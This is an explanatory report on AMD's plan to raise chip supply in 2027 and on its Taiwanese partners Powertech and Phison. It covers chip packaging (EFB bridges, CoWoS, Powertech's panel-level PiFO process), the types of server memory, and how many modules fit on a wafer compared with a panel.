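# Powertech and Phison as Taiwanese partners in AMD's 2027 increase in AI chip supply

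## The three companies, and the basics of chip packaging and memory

Lisa Su, the chief executive of the American chip designer AMD, said in Taipei in October 2026 that the company would substantially increase its chip supply in 2027 (AsiaOne, *AMD plans to substantially increase chip supply in 2027, CEO says*, 2026). Taiwanese media have named Powertech Technology, a chip packaging company, as a partner in that increase, and have linked Phison Electronics, a data storage company, to the supply of memory.

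### What each company does

AMD (Advanced Micro Devices) designs processors but owns no chip factories, or "fabs". AMD's *Form 10-K* for 2025, its annual filing with the US securities regulator, lists 1969 as its founding year and about 31,000 employees. Revenue rose 34% that year to $34.6 billion, according to AMD's *2025 Annual Report*. Its most important products for AI are CPUs and GPUs. A CPU, or central processing unit, runs the operating system and general programs. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, does many similar calculations at the same time, and such calculations make up most of the work of training and running an AI model. AMD competes mainly with Intel in CPUs and with Nvidia in GPUs.

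AMD has no fabs, so it has to buy nearly every manufacturing step from other companies. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips to other companies' designs, produces the silicon for AMD's high-performance processors. For packaging and testing, AMD lists two joint ventures with China's Tongfu Microelectronics and two Taiwanese contractors, Siliconware Precision Industries (SPIL) and King Yuan Electronics. Powertech is not on that list, but AMD (2026) named it in May 2026 when announcing more than $10 billion of investments across its Taiwanese suppliers and partners. Su intends to keep this "asset-light" model, as 吳 (2026) reported in *談台海衝突應變 蘇姿丰：台灣對半導體供應鏈至關重要*, though AMD now plans capacity with its partners three to five years ahead, up from one or two.

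Powertech, which AMD's documents call PTI, packages and tests chips for other companies. Such contractors are called OSATs, for outsourced semiconductor assembly and test. Powertech built its business on memory chips. In 2010 it formed an alliance with Elpida, then a Japanese memory maker, and the Taiwanese foundry UMC to develop packaging technology. TrendForce's *Powertech Bets NT$70B on World's First Panel-Level AI Chip Packaging in 2027* (2026) describes it as historically the world's largest contract packager and tester of memory chips, with Micron, Kioxia and SanDisk among its key customers. As late as July 2026, DIGITIMES's *力成FOPLP攜超微拚2027年首家量產 偕同博通衝光通訊商機* (2026) still introduced Powertech as a memory packager while reporting its plan to package AMD chips on large panels from the middle of 2027. That plan is a major departure from its memory business. Packagers make memory packages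 in enormous numbers, and each usually holds copies of one fairly small chip. A server processor joins several large, expensive chips through thousands of tiny connections, so a single bad joint can cost far more.

Phison, also Taiwanese, designs controllers for solid-state drives (SSDs), which have largely replaced spinning disks. The controller is a chip that manages the drive's memory. It assigns each piece of data a location, corrects errors when reading it back, and spreads writes evenly so that no part wears out early. Phison buys memory chips rather than making them, and sells finished storage products as well as bare controllers. Its chief executive, K.S. Pua, now presents the company as a provider of whole systems and has warned that memory shortages could be worse in 2027 (Han, 2026, *Phison shifts to system AI solutions with 2027 memory crunch looming*).

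### The AMD products concerned

AMD tied its May announcement to a new server CPU, code-named Venice, a new GPU, the Instinct MI450X, and Helios, a rack that holds both. TSMC makes Venice on its 2-nanometre process (The Star, *AMD plans to invest over US$10bil across Taiwan's AI sector*, 2026). The CPU had entered mass production by May, according to DIGITIMES's *AMD deepens Taiwan supply chain ties with US$10B-plus push* (2026). The core and GPU counts in the table come from *蘇姿丰vs.黃仁勳 AI機櫃戰 台鏈受惠股* (蔡, 2026), an article in a Taiwanese investor weekly. The date of the first Helios shipments comes from Su, as 吳 reported.

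| Product | What it is | Main features | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venice | Sixth-generation EPYC server CPU | TSMC 2-nanometre process; 256 cores | In mass production by May |
| Instinct MI450X | GPU for AI work | High-bandwidth memory inside the package | Going into Helios racks |
| Helios | Complete server rack | 72 Instinct GPUs, Venice CPUs, networking | Shipping since the third quarter |

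蔡 calls the GPU the MI455X, while AMD called it the MI450X in its May announcement. AMD also refers to an "MI450 series" in its annual filing, so the two names may well refer to the same chip or to close variants.

Customers have ordered these systems by the gigawatt, based on the electric power the installed equipment will draw. OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to deploy six gigawatts of AMD GPUs, starting with one gigawatt of the MI450 series. 蔡 also reports six gigawatts for Meta and two for Anthropic, and gives an estimated price of $5 million to $5.5 million for one Helios rack.

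According to 蔡, Su thinks AI supply depends on CPUs as well as GPUs. In her view, data centres that mostly trained models used about eight GPUs for each CPU, and the ratio is moving towards one to one as the work shifts to running models and to AI agents, which need a lot of scheduling and task-splitting. If that is even partly right, a shortage of finished Venice CPUs holds back AI systems too.

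### From wafer to rack

To make a Venice processor, AMD first sends design files to TSMC. Over several months, TSMC builds transistors and wiring layer by layer on a wafer, a polished disc of silicon 300 millimetres across. The finished wafer carries hundreds of copies of the same small rectangular circuit. A saw then cuts the copies apart, and each separate piece is called a die.

A die is what most people call a "chip", but a processor like Venice contains several dies. AMD splits its server processors into smaller dies, which it calls chiplets, so that a speck of dust or a flaw in the silicon ruins one small die instead of a whole large processor. The drawback is that the chiplets then have to be joined together.

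An OSAT enters the chain at the packaging stage. The foundry sends wafers to AMD's packaging partners in the Asia-Pacific region, sometimes after testing the dies on them. The packager connects good dies to each other and to a base, seals them against moisture and damage, and usually adds a metal lid to draw off heat. A final round of electrical tests follows. The result is the flat, square object that a computer technician would recognise as a processor. TSMC also does advanced packaging itself, so some processors are finished without passing through an OSAT.

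The processor then goes to a server manufacturer, which mounts it on a circuit board with memory, drives and network chips. For Helios, AMD names Sanmina, Wiwynn, Wistron and Inventec as the manufacturers. They install the boards in a rack, a tall cabinet with shared power, cooling and networking. AMD used to leave this level to its customers and system builders, as 蔡 explains, but with Helios it designs the entire rack, though it still does not manufacture it. In March 2025 AMD bought the server company ZT Systems, kept the design staff, and sold the factories to Sanmina that October.

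### Memory in an AI server

An AI server holds memory in three places, and the word "memory" in a news report can mean any of them.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits closest to the calculations, inside the GPU's own package, and holds the numbers that make up an AI model while the GPU works on them. It is a stack of DRAM dies with vertical connections running through the silicon. DRAM is fast memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. A stack of the current generation, HBM4, is fast because it has 2,048 data lines, against 64 on an ordinary memory module. Capacity also matters, because a model that does not fit in one GPU's memory has to be split across several GPUs. 蔡 gives 288 gigabytes per GPU for Nvidia's competing system, Vera Rubin, and 50% more for Helios. For Helios, that is 432 gigabytes per GPU, or about 31 terabytes in a rack of 72. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron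 make HBM in large volume.

Ordinary DRAM uses the same kind of memory cell without the tall stacks. It sits on modules plugged into the server board near the CPU and holds the programs and data the CPU is using. The same three manufacturers dominate this market, with smaller producers in Taiwan and China. Su flew on to South Korea, home of Samsung and SK Hynix, on the day of the Taipei remarks and told reporters that AMD was working closely with memory makers to secure supply, according to AsiaOne.

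NAND flash keeps its contents without power. It is used in SSDs, which are further from the processor than DRAM is. It takes hundreds of times longer than DRAM to respond, but costs much less per gigabyte. Data centres use it to store training data, copies of the model, and anything else that has to survive a restart. Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron, Kioxia and SanDisk make most of it. An SSD also needs a controller, which is Phison's speciality.

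The effect of a memory shortage on AMD depends on where the memory is installed. HBM is part of the GPU package, so AMD cannot finish a GPU without it. Server manufacturers install DRAM modules and SSDs later. If these run short, servers ship late and customers may put off their orders, but AMD can still complete its processors. Phison's products belong to this later stage.

### Substrates, 2.5D packaging and CoWoS

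The base of every large processor package is the substrate, a small and very dense circuit board made of layers of resin and copper. The contacts on a die are much too close together for a server board, so the substrate spreads them out to a spacing the board can handle. It also carries power to the die. The substrate makers in AMD's May announcement are Unimicron, Nan Ya PCB and Kinsus, all Taiwanese.

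A substrate can also carry signals between dies, as it did for years in AMD's server processors. But copper lines in a substrate are roughly ten micrometres wide, while lines on silicon can be narrower than one micrometre. Fewer of the wide lines fit along the edge of a die, so each has to carry more data per second over a longer path, which uses more power. An ordinary substrate is impractical for a GPU with several HBM stacks, each with 2,048 data lines.

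A redistribution layer, or RDL, can provide finer wiring than a substrate. It is a thin insulating film containing metal lines, which the packager builds with methods borrowed from chip fabs. Its basic function is to carry a die's connections to other positions. The lines are typically a few micrometres wide, narrower than those in a substrate but wider than those on silicon.

In 2.5D packaging, the dies sit side by side on a layer with much finer wiring than the substrate beneath it. The name places the method between flat packaging (2D) and stacking dies on top of each other (3D). The layer can be a full sheet of silicon, called an interposer, or an RDL. A compromise is the silicon bridge, a small piece of silicon with dense wiring placed only where two dies meet, which saves the cost of a full sheet. AMD's elevated fanout bridge (EFB), which connects the dies in Venice, uses this approach.

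TSMC calls its family of 2.5D processes CoWoS, for "chip on wafer on substrate", which is the order of assembly. TSMC attaches finished dies (the chips) to a wafer that carries the fine wiring, cuts this wafer into modules, and mounts each module on its own substrate. The wafer is the same kind of round 300-millimetre disc that the dies are cut from, and this format affects capacity.

### Why packaging can limit output

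A processor is finished only when every part of it has arrived and the assembly has worked. Suppose AMD has good dies for D processors in a given month, packaging lines for P, substrates for S and, in the case of GPUs, HBM for M. If a share y of the completed packages pass their tests (the yield), then:

finished processors = y × the smallest of D, P, S and M

More wafers raise D, but if P is the smallest number, the extra dies go into storage. Likewise, a new packaging line doesn't increase output in a month when dies are the bottleneck.

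P can easily be the small number, because the layer that carries the dies is much larger than a die. As an illustration with round figures that are not AMD's, if a processor has eight compute dies of 100 square millimetres each, and the fine-wiring layer beneath them measures 50 by 50 millimetres, one wafer yields about 640 dies, enough for 80 processors. A wafer of the same size holds only 21 of the wiring layers. Each wafer of compute dies would therefore need almost four wafers of packaging work, even if nothing went wrong. This ratio gets worse as packages get larger. A packaging wafer goes through far fewer steps than a 2-nanometre one and is much cheaper, but somebody still has to build the lines to process it.

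By late 2026 this had become a constraint. DIGITIMES's *伺服器CPU轉向類CoWoS 日月光與矽品產能2027首超Amkor* (2026) reported in November that TSMC's CoWoS lines were full and that AI accelerators, which include AMD's and Nvidia's GPUs, had priority. Orders for server CPUs were moving to OSATs that offer similar processes, and the article names ASE, SPIL and the American company Amkor as recipients. Outside packagers therefore matter to AMD primarily for CPUs such as Venice.

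吳 (2026) reported in *超微蘇姿丰訪台密會台積電 證實在台百億美元投資將加碼* that Su said demand still exceeded supply and that AMD was working with TSMC, packaging and test companies, and substrate suppliers to add capacity faster. Su also told reporters that AMD would need more advanced wafer capacity, according to AsiaOne. D is therefore tight as well as P, so a new packaging line won't necessarily raise AMD's output by the same amount.

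AMD also cannot send its dies to just any packager with spare capacity. When a package fails its final test, all the good dies in it are usually scrapped. With eight compute dies in each package, a packaging yield of 90% instead of 99% would waste 72 more good dies for every 100 processors started. A chip company therefore puts a new packaging process through qualification before volume production, which involves months of tests for heat, mechanical stress and electrical performance.

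## 2021 to 2025: the elevated fanout bridge, AMD's way of joining chips

Packagers have to qualify the elevated fanout bridge (EFB) process for Venice, AMD's server CPU. AMD introduced EFB in November 2021 on a GPU for supercomputers, did not use it in the next GPU generation, and has now brought it back for Venice. These choices depended mostly on how many wires two dies need between them.

### Why two dies need so many wires

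A substrate has room for relatively few wires between dies, so for years AMD's EPYC server CPUs sent data over each wire at high speed. A circuit at the edge of one die gathers data from many slow parallel lines and sends it over a few fast ones, and a circuit on the other die spreads it out again. Engineers call the pair a SerDes, for serialiser/deserialiser. It works over the coarse copper wiring of an ordinary substrate, but it takes up die area, uses energy and adds a little delay at each end.

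This trade isn't possible with HBM, because the HBM standard fixes a wide and fairly slow interface. HBM2E, the generation AMD used in 2021, has 1,024 data lines per stack. A stack is about a centimetre across, so it needs roughly 100 data lines per millimetre of edge, plus lines for clocks, commands and shielding. A substrate with ten-micrometre lines and gaps fits about 50 lines per millimetre in one layer.

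The spacing of the contacts limits the number of connections even more. Solder bumps that join silicon to a substrate are typically up to 150 micrometres apart, and at that spacing about 44 fit in a square millimetre. *Enabling Heterogenous Integration Through Chiplet Architectures* (Dhavaleswarapu, 2024), a talk by one of AMD's packaging architects, gives a minimum spacing of 35 to 45 micrometres for 2.5D packages. That allows 500 to 800 connections per square millimetre, so more than ten times as many wires can leave the same area of die.

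### Three places for the fine wiring

AMD first used a full silicon interposer in 2015, on a graphics chip called Fiji. TSMC's version of this interposer is called CoWoS-S. The interposer is a sheet of silicon between the dies and the substrate, and it provides dense wiring across its whole area, even where the dies don't need it. Power and outside signals have to cross it through copper-filled holes called through-silicon vias (TSVs), which add manufacturing steps and weaken fast signals.

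Intel's embedded multi-die interconnect bridge (EMIB) uses silicon only where two dies meet. The substrate manufacturer makes a cavity in the substrate and sets a small bridge into it, and the edges of both dies overlap the bridge. This is usually cheaper than an interposer, according to SemiAccurate's *AMD outs Milan-X, MI200, and bridges* (2021), but the substrate is hard to make because it needs very fine contacts over the bridge and coarse ones everywhere else.

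In EFB, AMD kept the small bridge but moved it from the substrate to a thin moulded layer between the substrate and the dies, next to copper pillars that make all the other connections. *The next frontier* (Swaminathan, 2022), an article by AMD's advanced packaging lead, presents this as cleaner than putting the bridge in a cavity in the substrate.

| Layer, from the top | CoWoS-S | EMIB | EFB |
|---|---|---|---|
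| Dies | Side by side | Side by side | Side by side |
| Fine wiring | One silicon sheet under all dies | Small bridges where dies meet | Small bridges where dies meet |
| Material around the wiring | More silicon | The substrate itself | Moulded resin |
| Route for power | TSVs through the sheet | Up through the substrate, around the bridge | Copper pillars beside the bridge |
| Substrate | Conventional | Special, with cavities and fine contacts | Conventional |

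TSMC's CoWoS-L is closely related to EFB. *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects* (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026) likens it to a process from the chip designer Marvell that places bridges and tall copper pillars in an organic layer and attaches the main dies last. A third TSMC variant, CoWoS-R, has an organic RDL and no silicon in the wiring layer.

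By AMD's figures, EFB loses very little electrical performance compared with an interposer. Dhavaleswarapu puts silicon wiring at 500 to 1,000 wires per millimetre in each layer, compared with 220 to 250 for an RDL alone. Moving one bit takes about 0.2 to 0.3 picojoules in EFB and about 0.3 across an interposer. These are broad ranges for classes of package, so the small energy difference is weak evidence that EFB is more efficient.

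### How EFB goes together

Swaminathan describes the finished structure but leaves out most of the manufacturing steps, so the order below is the usual one for this kind of package. It fits AMD's label for EFB, "die last", which means the expensive dies go on after the bridge layer is complete.

The packager starts with a flat temporary carrier and plates copper pillars onto it. Lithography, the projection of a pattern through a mask, sets their positions. The pillars carry power and outside signals straight down to the substrate. They are solid copper and much wider than a TSV, so they lose less voltage, and the packager doesn't have to etch holes through silicon. The pillars must all reach the same height, or some of the later joints won't connect.

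A machine then sets the bridges into gaps between the pillars. Most of the cost advantage over an interposer comes from this step. One of Intel's recent test bridges measures 3 by 18 millimetres, and a 300-millimetre wafer yields about 1,200 of them. If each package needs ten, one wafer is enough for about 120 packages. The same wafer would yield only 21 full interposers of 50 by 50 millimetres.

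Alignment is harder with EFB than with an interposer, where one mask defines all the wiring. Each die has to land on a bridge and the surrounding pillars at once, and with contacts 40 micrometres apart, an error of ten micrometres is serious. EFB still has the advantage over EMIB, because a flat carrier is a better surface to work on than a cavity in a resin board. Swaminathan reports that EFB's placement accuracy is better than EMIB's.

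The bridge also obstructs power delivery. Pillars can't be placed where the bridge is, so the part of the die above it has to draw current sideways from the surrounding area. EMIB has the same weakness, which Intel's newer EMIB-T addresses by running TSVs through the bridge. Ahmad and colleagues report Intel's claim that this cuts the voltage drop by 68% to 80%. Marvell's process also has TSVs in its bridges. These TSVs bring back some of the cost and complexity that bridges originally avoided, but only over a small area.

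The packager then moulds resin around the pillars and bridges, lets it harden, and grinds the surface flat until the copper shows. This leaves a solid sheet that can replace an interposer. But resin shrinks as it cures, which can push a bridge out of position, and it expands more than silicon when heated, so the whole sheet tends to bend. Thinner bridges help keep the layer thin. Yole SystemPlus' *2.5D & 3D Packaging Comparison 2022* (2022), an analysis of dismantled chips, describes the bridge in one AMD product as "ultra-thin".

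The packager attaches the processor dies and memory stacks only after building the bridge layer, placing them face down with tiny solder joints called microbumps. It can inspect the layer first and leave faulty positions empty, so a bad layer wastes only some copper, resin and cheap silicon. In a die-first process, which AMD used for its Navi 31 graphics chip, the dies are already in the resin when the packager builds the wiring, so a fault in the wiring can ruin them.

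Finally, the packager removes the carrier, cuts the sheet into modules and solders each module to its substrate with ordinary coarse bumps. The substrate has no cavity and no microbumps, so AMD can buy it from any maker of high-end substrates. Large modules are still difficult to mount because they bend in the soldering oven. Ahmad and colleagues describe a recent module from Lightmatter, which makes optical interconnects. The module, with a silicon interposer of about 2,100 square millimetres, bent by about 59 micrometres at soldering temperature, and the company had to hold the substrate flat with a magnetic fixture. An EFB module contains less silicon and more resin, so it will bend differently, but it has to meet a similar tolerance.

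EFB uses less silicon and fewer TSVs than the interposer it replaces, but its moulded layer covers as much area, so a round carrier holds no more moulded layers than interposers. Powertech's version uses square panels to save carrier area as well.

### The first product: Instinct MI250X

Forrest Norrod, the head of AMD's data centre group, presented the Instinct MI200 series at an AMD event in November 2021. Its top model, the MI250X, has two GPU dies with a total of 58 billion transistors, and 128 gigabytes of memory in eight HBM2E stacks. Swaminathan says AMD delivered the tens of thousands of these GPUs that Frontier required. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, was the world's first exascale supercomputer, meaning it could do a billion billion calculations per second.

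The memory bandwidth follows from the wire count:

8 stacks × 1,024 bits × 3.2 gigabits per second ÷ 8 bits per byte = 3,276.8 gigabytes per second

That is about 3.3 terabytes per second. AMD calculates the same figure, 3.2768 terabytes per second, in an endnote in Chip Scale Review (2022), using 4,096 bits for each of two GPU dies. The inputs also agree, since 4,096 bits is four stacks of 1,024. The endnote gives a memory clock of 1,600 megahertz, which matches the speed because HBM transfers data twice per clock cycle. The bandwidth figure is a theoretical peak. On the same basis, Nvidia's A100 had 2.039 terabytes per second.

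The bridges joined each GPU die to its memory, but did not join the two GPU dies to each other. *Realizing the AMD Exascale Heterogeneous Processor Vision* (Smith, Loh and colleagues, 2024), a paper by AMD engineers, describes the connection between the GPU dies as a "2D" link, AMD's term for wiring in the ordinary substrate. According to 3D InCites, this link ran at 25 gigabits per second per lane and carried 400 gigabytes per second, counting both directions. Together, the eight sets of bridge wiring had about eight times that bandwidth. Partly because of this difference in bandwidth, an MI250X appears to software as two GPUs.

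AMD did not name the packager at the launch. James, a chip analyst at TechInsights, guessed within weeks that it was an OSAT and not TSMC. He pointed to an AMD patent on this type of structure and to a similar process, Fan-Out Embedded Bridge, which SPIL had presented at a 2020 conference and in which the bridge also goes in first. His firm later took apart an MI210, the smaller relative of the MI250X. TechInsights' *Disruptive Event* identifies the MI210's package as SPIL's Fan-Out Embedded Bridge and rules out InFO-L, the TSMC bridge process in Apple's M1 Ultra. SPIL therefore almost certainly packaged the MI250X as well, though the direct evidence is for the MI210.

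So SPIL has had this kind of process in production since about 2021. But supercomputer GPUs sell in the tens of thousands and server CPUs in the millions, so the MI250X is weak evidence that anyone can make EFB packages cheaply and in volume.

### Why the MI300 generation went to TSMC

AMD returned to a silicon interposer for its next GPUs, the MI300 series of 2023. The MI300X stacks up to eight GPU dies on four I/O dies, which handle memory and outside connections. TSMC's hybrid bonding joins the stacked dies by pressing their copper pads directly together, without solder. The stacked dies sit on a CoWoS interposer with eight stacks of HBM3, as TechInsights' *AMD Instinct MI300X Processor Floorplan Analysis* describes. AMD calls this combination of hybrid bonding and an interposer "3.5D".

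The layout probably explains most of the choice. The four I/O dies form a two-by-two block and have to work as one chip. Each exchanges data with two neighbouring I/O dies and two memory stacks, so dense wiring runs along most of its edge. Bridges save the most silicon when only short stretches of edge need fine wiring. This package would need many bridges, which would reduce the saving and add pieces to align. Smith and colleagues also note that AMD typically uses interposers and EFB only between dies directly next to each other, so EFB had no advantage in reach.

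The design and the supply chain suggest that AMD also had a practical reason to use TSMC's CoWoS line. TSMC was already making the dies and bonding them together, so sending the bonded stacks to that line kept the riskiest steps inside one company. This matters because a failed package can waste a dozen good dies. It would also fit Swaminathan's general rule that AMD picks a package for each product by weighing power, performance, area and cost.

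AMD paid for this later, when its GPUs had to share full CoWoS lines with Nvidia's.

### Why Venice needs a bridge

For years, AMD's server CPUs did not need dense wiring between dies. Starting with Rome, the second EPYC generation, in 2019, AMD put the cores on several small compute dies around a central I/O die and ran the links between them through the substrate. Data from the memory modules passes through the I/O die to the compute die that requested it. Swaminathan wrote in 2022 that this worked because SerDes links could supply the relatively modest bandwidth CPUs needed. He wrote that GPUs required denser wiring because they needed more than a terabyte per second from memory.

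Venice is past that mark, with 16 channels of memory running at up to 12,800 million transfers per second. At eight bytes per transfer, each processor gets 1,638.4 gigabytes per second, the figure AMD publishes, which is half the memory bandwidth of the MI250X. Its predecessor, Turin, had 614 gigabytes per second from 12 channels, according to StorageReview's *AMD 6th Gen EPYC Venice* (2026).

The change is larger per compute die. The 192-core version of Turin has twelve compute dies, so an even share of the memory bandwidth is about 51 gigabytes per second for each. The 256-core Venice has eight 32-core dies, and each one's share is about 205 gigabytes per second, four times as much. With ordinary memory modules at 8,000 million transfers per second, the Venice share is 128 gigabytes per second, still two and a half times Turin's. Chips and Cheese's *CES 2026* (2026) estimates the area of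 a Venice compute die at about 165 square millimetres, which is only about 13 millimetres along a side if it is square.

Chips and Cheese also noticed that Venice has two I/O dies where earlier EPYC processors had one. Together they cover just over 700 square millimetres, compared with about 400 before. XPU.pub's *AMD Scales Epyc 9006 “Venice” to 256 Cores* also describes two I/O dies in the large version of Venice, which has all 16 memory channels. The two dies need a link between them, which no recent EPYC has needed. If a server spreads its data evenly over all the channels, half of what the cores read comes from the far I/O die. At full speed, the link would carry around 800 gigabytes per second, about twice what the substrate carried between the GPU dies of the MI250X.

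Saving power is only a modest reason to use the bridge. Moving 1,638 gigabytes per second across it at 0.25 picojoules per bit takes about 3 watts. If a SerDes link through the substrate takes 2 picojoules per bit, a plausible round figure, the same traffic takes about 26 watts. The bridge would then save about 23 watts, while the largest Venice draws up to 600. Wide parallel links also lower the delay, because they skip the conversion to a fast serial stream and back. They need no retraining (a short recalibration of the link) when parts of the processor go to sleep and wake up, as TechPowerUp noted of Strix Halo, an AMD laptop processor that already uses such links.

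AMD had a cheaper option than EFB for Venice, since Strix Halo connects its dies with an RDL and no bridge. At Dhavaleswarapu's densities, an RDL might even have been enough for Venice's compute dies, because 13 millimetres of edge at 220 wires per millimetre gives nearly 2,900 wires in a single layer. Perhaps AMD chose EFB because of the link between the I/O dies, or to leave room for later generations. In late 2025 AMD said only that Venice would have 2.5D packaging, according to ServeTheHome's *AMD EPYC Venice 2026 with 1.3x Thread Density and 1.7x Performance*. It was not clear from photographs in January 2026 which of the two methods Venice used, and Chips and Cheese compared the package to both Strix Halo and the MI250X. AMD then named EFB in its May 2026 announcement.

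The choice of packaging is hard to reverse. Smith and colleagues point out that EPYC I/O dies from before Venice lack the interface for EFB links. Dies designed for a bridge, with thousands of closely spaced contacts, also can't use the coarse wiring of a substrate without a redesign. If AMD runs short of EFB packaging, it can't finish those Venice processors in the older, more plentiful kind of package.

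AMD has more freedom to choose who joins its chips. TechInsights argued after the MI210 teardown that SPIL's process gave AMD leverage in choosing its manufacturing partners, and that leverage matters more now that TSMC's lines are full. AMD is developing the next wafer-based version of EFB with both ASE and SPIL, while Powertech makes EFB on panels.

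## 2016 to 2025: Powertech's move from round wafers to square panels

Powertech began researching panels in 2016, five years before AMD launched its first EFB product. It wanted to keep the basic steps of fan-out packaging, in which the wiring spreads beyond the edge of each die, but replace the round 300-millimetre carrier with a rectangular one several times as large. This is called fan-out panel-level packaging, or FOPLP. Powertech had a working process within about three years, but for a long time it had little to make on its panels except small, cheap chips.

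### Small chips first

Powertech kept the project secret for two years. In September 2018 it broke ground in Hsinchu on what it called the world's first plant for commercial FOPLP, with a budget of NT$50 billion (US$1.63 billion) over five years (Wang, 2018, *Powertech to build advanced packaging fab*). The chairman, D.K. Tsai, said that shrinking transistors was getting harder and more expensive. Chip designers who can't count on smaller transistors have to put more dies into each package, which makes packages larger. Powertech expected demand from AI, connected devices and self-driving cars, and planned to open the plant in the second half of 2020.

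The first orders were more modest. In May 2018 DIGITIMES reported, citing industry sources, that MediaTek, a Taiwanese designer of phone chips, had ordered panel packaging for power-management chips, which supply the other parts of a device with the right voltages. These chips were sensible to learn on because they have few connections, don't need fine wiring, and cost very little if spoiled.

Accounts differ on how far Powertech's move to panels went. Powertech reached mass production in 2019 and has worked in the field longest, according to TrendForce's *FOPLP Heats Up* (2025), which draws on Taiwan's Economic Daily News. The trade publisher I-Connect007 also counts Powertech among four prominent Asian suppliers by 2019. But in September 2025 the Commercial Times, another Taiwanese paper, reported that panel packaging was only then entering small-scale production, with Powertech and the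 display maker Innolux leading in power-management chips and similar parts. The "mass production" of 2019 was therefore probably a fairly small business. The claim that Powertech has worked in the field longest is also doubtful, since ASE had invested in panels for more than ten years by early 2026, as Wang and Li found in *ASE accelerates panel-level packaging push with fully automated 310mm line by 2026*.

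Cost was one reason for the slow growth. David Fang, Powertech's chief technology officer, told a trade show in 2017 that panels were three to five times as efficient as wafers for modules larger than 10 by 10 millimetres. However, the initial investment per module was 30% to 40% higher, according to *IFTLE 358 SEMICON Taiwan Part 3* (Garrou, 2017). A panel line recovers that investment only if it stays busy. Small chips could in principle provide enough work, but wafer lines already packaged them well, and many of those lines had long since paid for themselves.

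The worldwide market for panel-level packaging was still small in 2024. LaPedus's *Taiwan's Powertech Expands Panel-Level Packaging Capacity* cites an estimate by the research firm Yole Group that it brought in about $160 million from almost 80,000 panels, or roughly $2,000 a panel. Powertech's total revenue in the last quarter of 2025 was more than four times that market's 2024 revenue, and nearly all of it came from other work.

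Powertech saw the AI opportunity early. In *FOPLP as a solution for heterogeneous integration* (2020), Hsu, one of its senior directors, proposed joining a GPU to HBM with panel-made wiring as a cheaper alternative to a silicon interposer. But in July 2024 the company was still looking for chip designers to work with, as Han and Shen reported in *PTI engaged in FOPLP, seeking collaboration*.

By then customers were becoming interested in panels. AMD and other chip companies had begun talks with TSMC and OSATs about panel packaging in the second quarter of 2024, according to a TrendForce analysis published by TechPowerUp. The analysts expected AI GPUs on panels in 2027 or 2028. In July 2025 Tsai said that clients had responded well to Powertech's new panel products. In *PTI overcomes awkward phase with FOPLP, expects major growth from 2026*, Han and Chen presented this as the end of an awkward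 period for the technology. The main change was in demand. AI processors had become large enough for a square carrier to make a real difference, and TSMC's round-wafer lines were full.

### The steps of PiFO

Powertech now offers a process called PiFO for AI chips. In 2020 the name meant "Pillars in Fan Out", a package for phone processors in which the die sat between an upper and a lower RDL connected by tall copper pillars. Hsu's article in Chip Scale Review (2020) described a separate, newer design with silicon bridges, called chip-embedded fan-out. The current PiFO has both pillars and bridges, so Powertech seems to have combined the two designs under the older name.

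According to TrendForce's August 2026 summary of Powertech's description, the process starts with the bottom redistribution layer (RDL), which is wiring built directly on the panel. The panel is a stiff sheet, usually glass or metal, that serves as a temporary base. Powertech coats the panel with an insulating film, uses light to open a pattern in the film, and plates copper into the openings. It repeats these steps for each further layer.

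Silicon bridges come next. A foundry makes them in advance because their wiring is too fine for a packaging line to produce. *Chip package structure using silicon interposer as interconnection bridge*, a Powertech patent application (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021), gives typical dimensions. Lines on the bridge are no more than one micrometre wide, and the contacts that use the bridge are at most 30 micrometres apart. Power and ground contacts are further apart and connect through copper pillars beside the bridge.

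The packager then attaches the processor and HBM dies with microbumps, moulds resin around the parts and builds the upper RDL on the moulded surface. Finally, it cuts the panel into modules and mounts each one on a conventional substrate insulated with a resin film called ABF.

Taken literally, that order, which comes from TrendForce's summary, means the packager attaches the processors before building the upper RDL. This carries the same risk to good dies as a die-first process, and the RDL would sit between the hot silicon and its cooler. In the patent application, the resin surrounds only the bridge and the pillars. The upper RDL covers that layer, and the processors sit on top of it. ASE builds its bridge packages in much the same way. The patent application's order is more plausible for a large AI processor, and TrendForce's summary may have grouped the bridges and microbumps together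 because they do the same job.

Brown (2026) gives a rather different account in *Powertech's PiFO Gambit*, saying that PiFO replaces the silicon interposer with a glass substrate and copper pillars. Brown also says the glass costs about 30% less to make and removes heat better. The heat claim is hard to accept, because ordinary glass conducts heat only about a hundredth as well as silicon. Perhaps the glass Brown describes is the temporary panel, which doesn't remain in the finished product.

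### PiFO and AMD's bridge

PiFO and EFB have very similar designs, with the same bridges and copper pillars in a moulded layer. Powertech filed its patent application in Taiwan in September 2019, two years before AMD presented the MI250X. Powertech had therefore designed such a structure by then, but the application is not evidence that it could manufacture one.

It's less clear whether Powertech will use the PiFO steps for AMD. Its public description of PiFO concerns custom AI chips with HBM, while Venice has no HBM. *Powertech bets on AMD FOPLP mass production in 2027* (Han, 2026) lists the AMD project separately from Powertech's work with Broadcom on RDLs in Singapore, so the company may be developing more than one process for large chips. AMD's published descriptions of EFB also omit details that would settle the question, such as how many RDLs the package has and which side of the bridge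 they are on.

AMD's version is most likely a variant of PiFO, since Powertech would have little reason to develop two unrelated ways of putting bridges in resin. Still, PiFO figures, including yields and units per panel, may not apply exactly to Venice.

### How many modules fit on a panel

Powertech's panel measures 510 by 515 millimetres and has an area of 262,650 square millimetres, about 3.7 times that of a 300-millimetre wafer (70,686 square millimetres).

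Output can rise by more than that, because large squares fit badly into a circle. If each module is 70 millimetres square, and ignoring edge margins and the width of saw cuts, the panel holds 49 modules in seven rows of seven. The wafer holds at most 10, with a row of four across the middle and a row of three above and below it, so the panel holds 4.9 times as many.

In a real factory the gap would probably be wider. The row of four is offset from the other two by half a module, so a saw can't separate all ten with straight cuts across the wafer. A plain grid holds nine, but its corners lie only 1.5 millimetres from the wafer's edge, and packagers usually leave more than that unused. With a 3-millimetre margin, a practical layout holds eight. All 49 still fit on the panel with a margin of nearly 10 millimetres on every side.

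The advantage depends on the size of the module:

| Module size (mm) | On a 300 mm wafer | On a 510 × 515 mm panel | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 × 31 | 40 | 160 | 4.0 times |
| 50 × 50 | 21 | 100 | 4.8 times |
| 70 × 70 | 10 | 49 | 4.9 times |
| 100 × 100 | 4 | 25 | 6.3 times |

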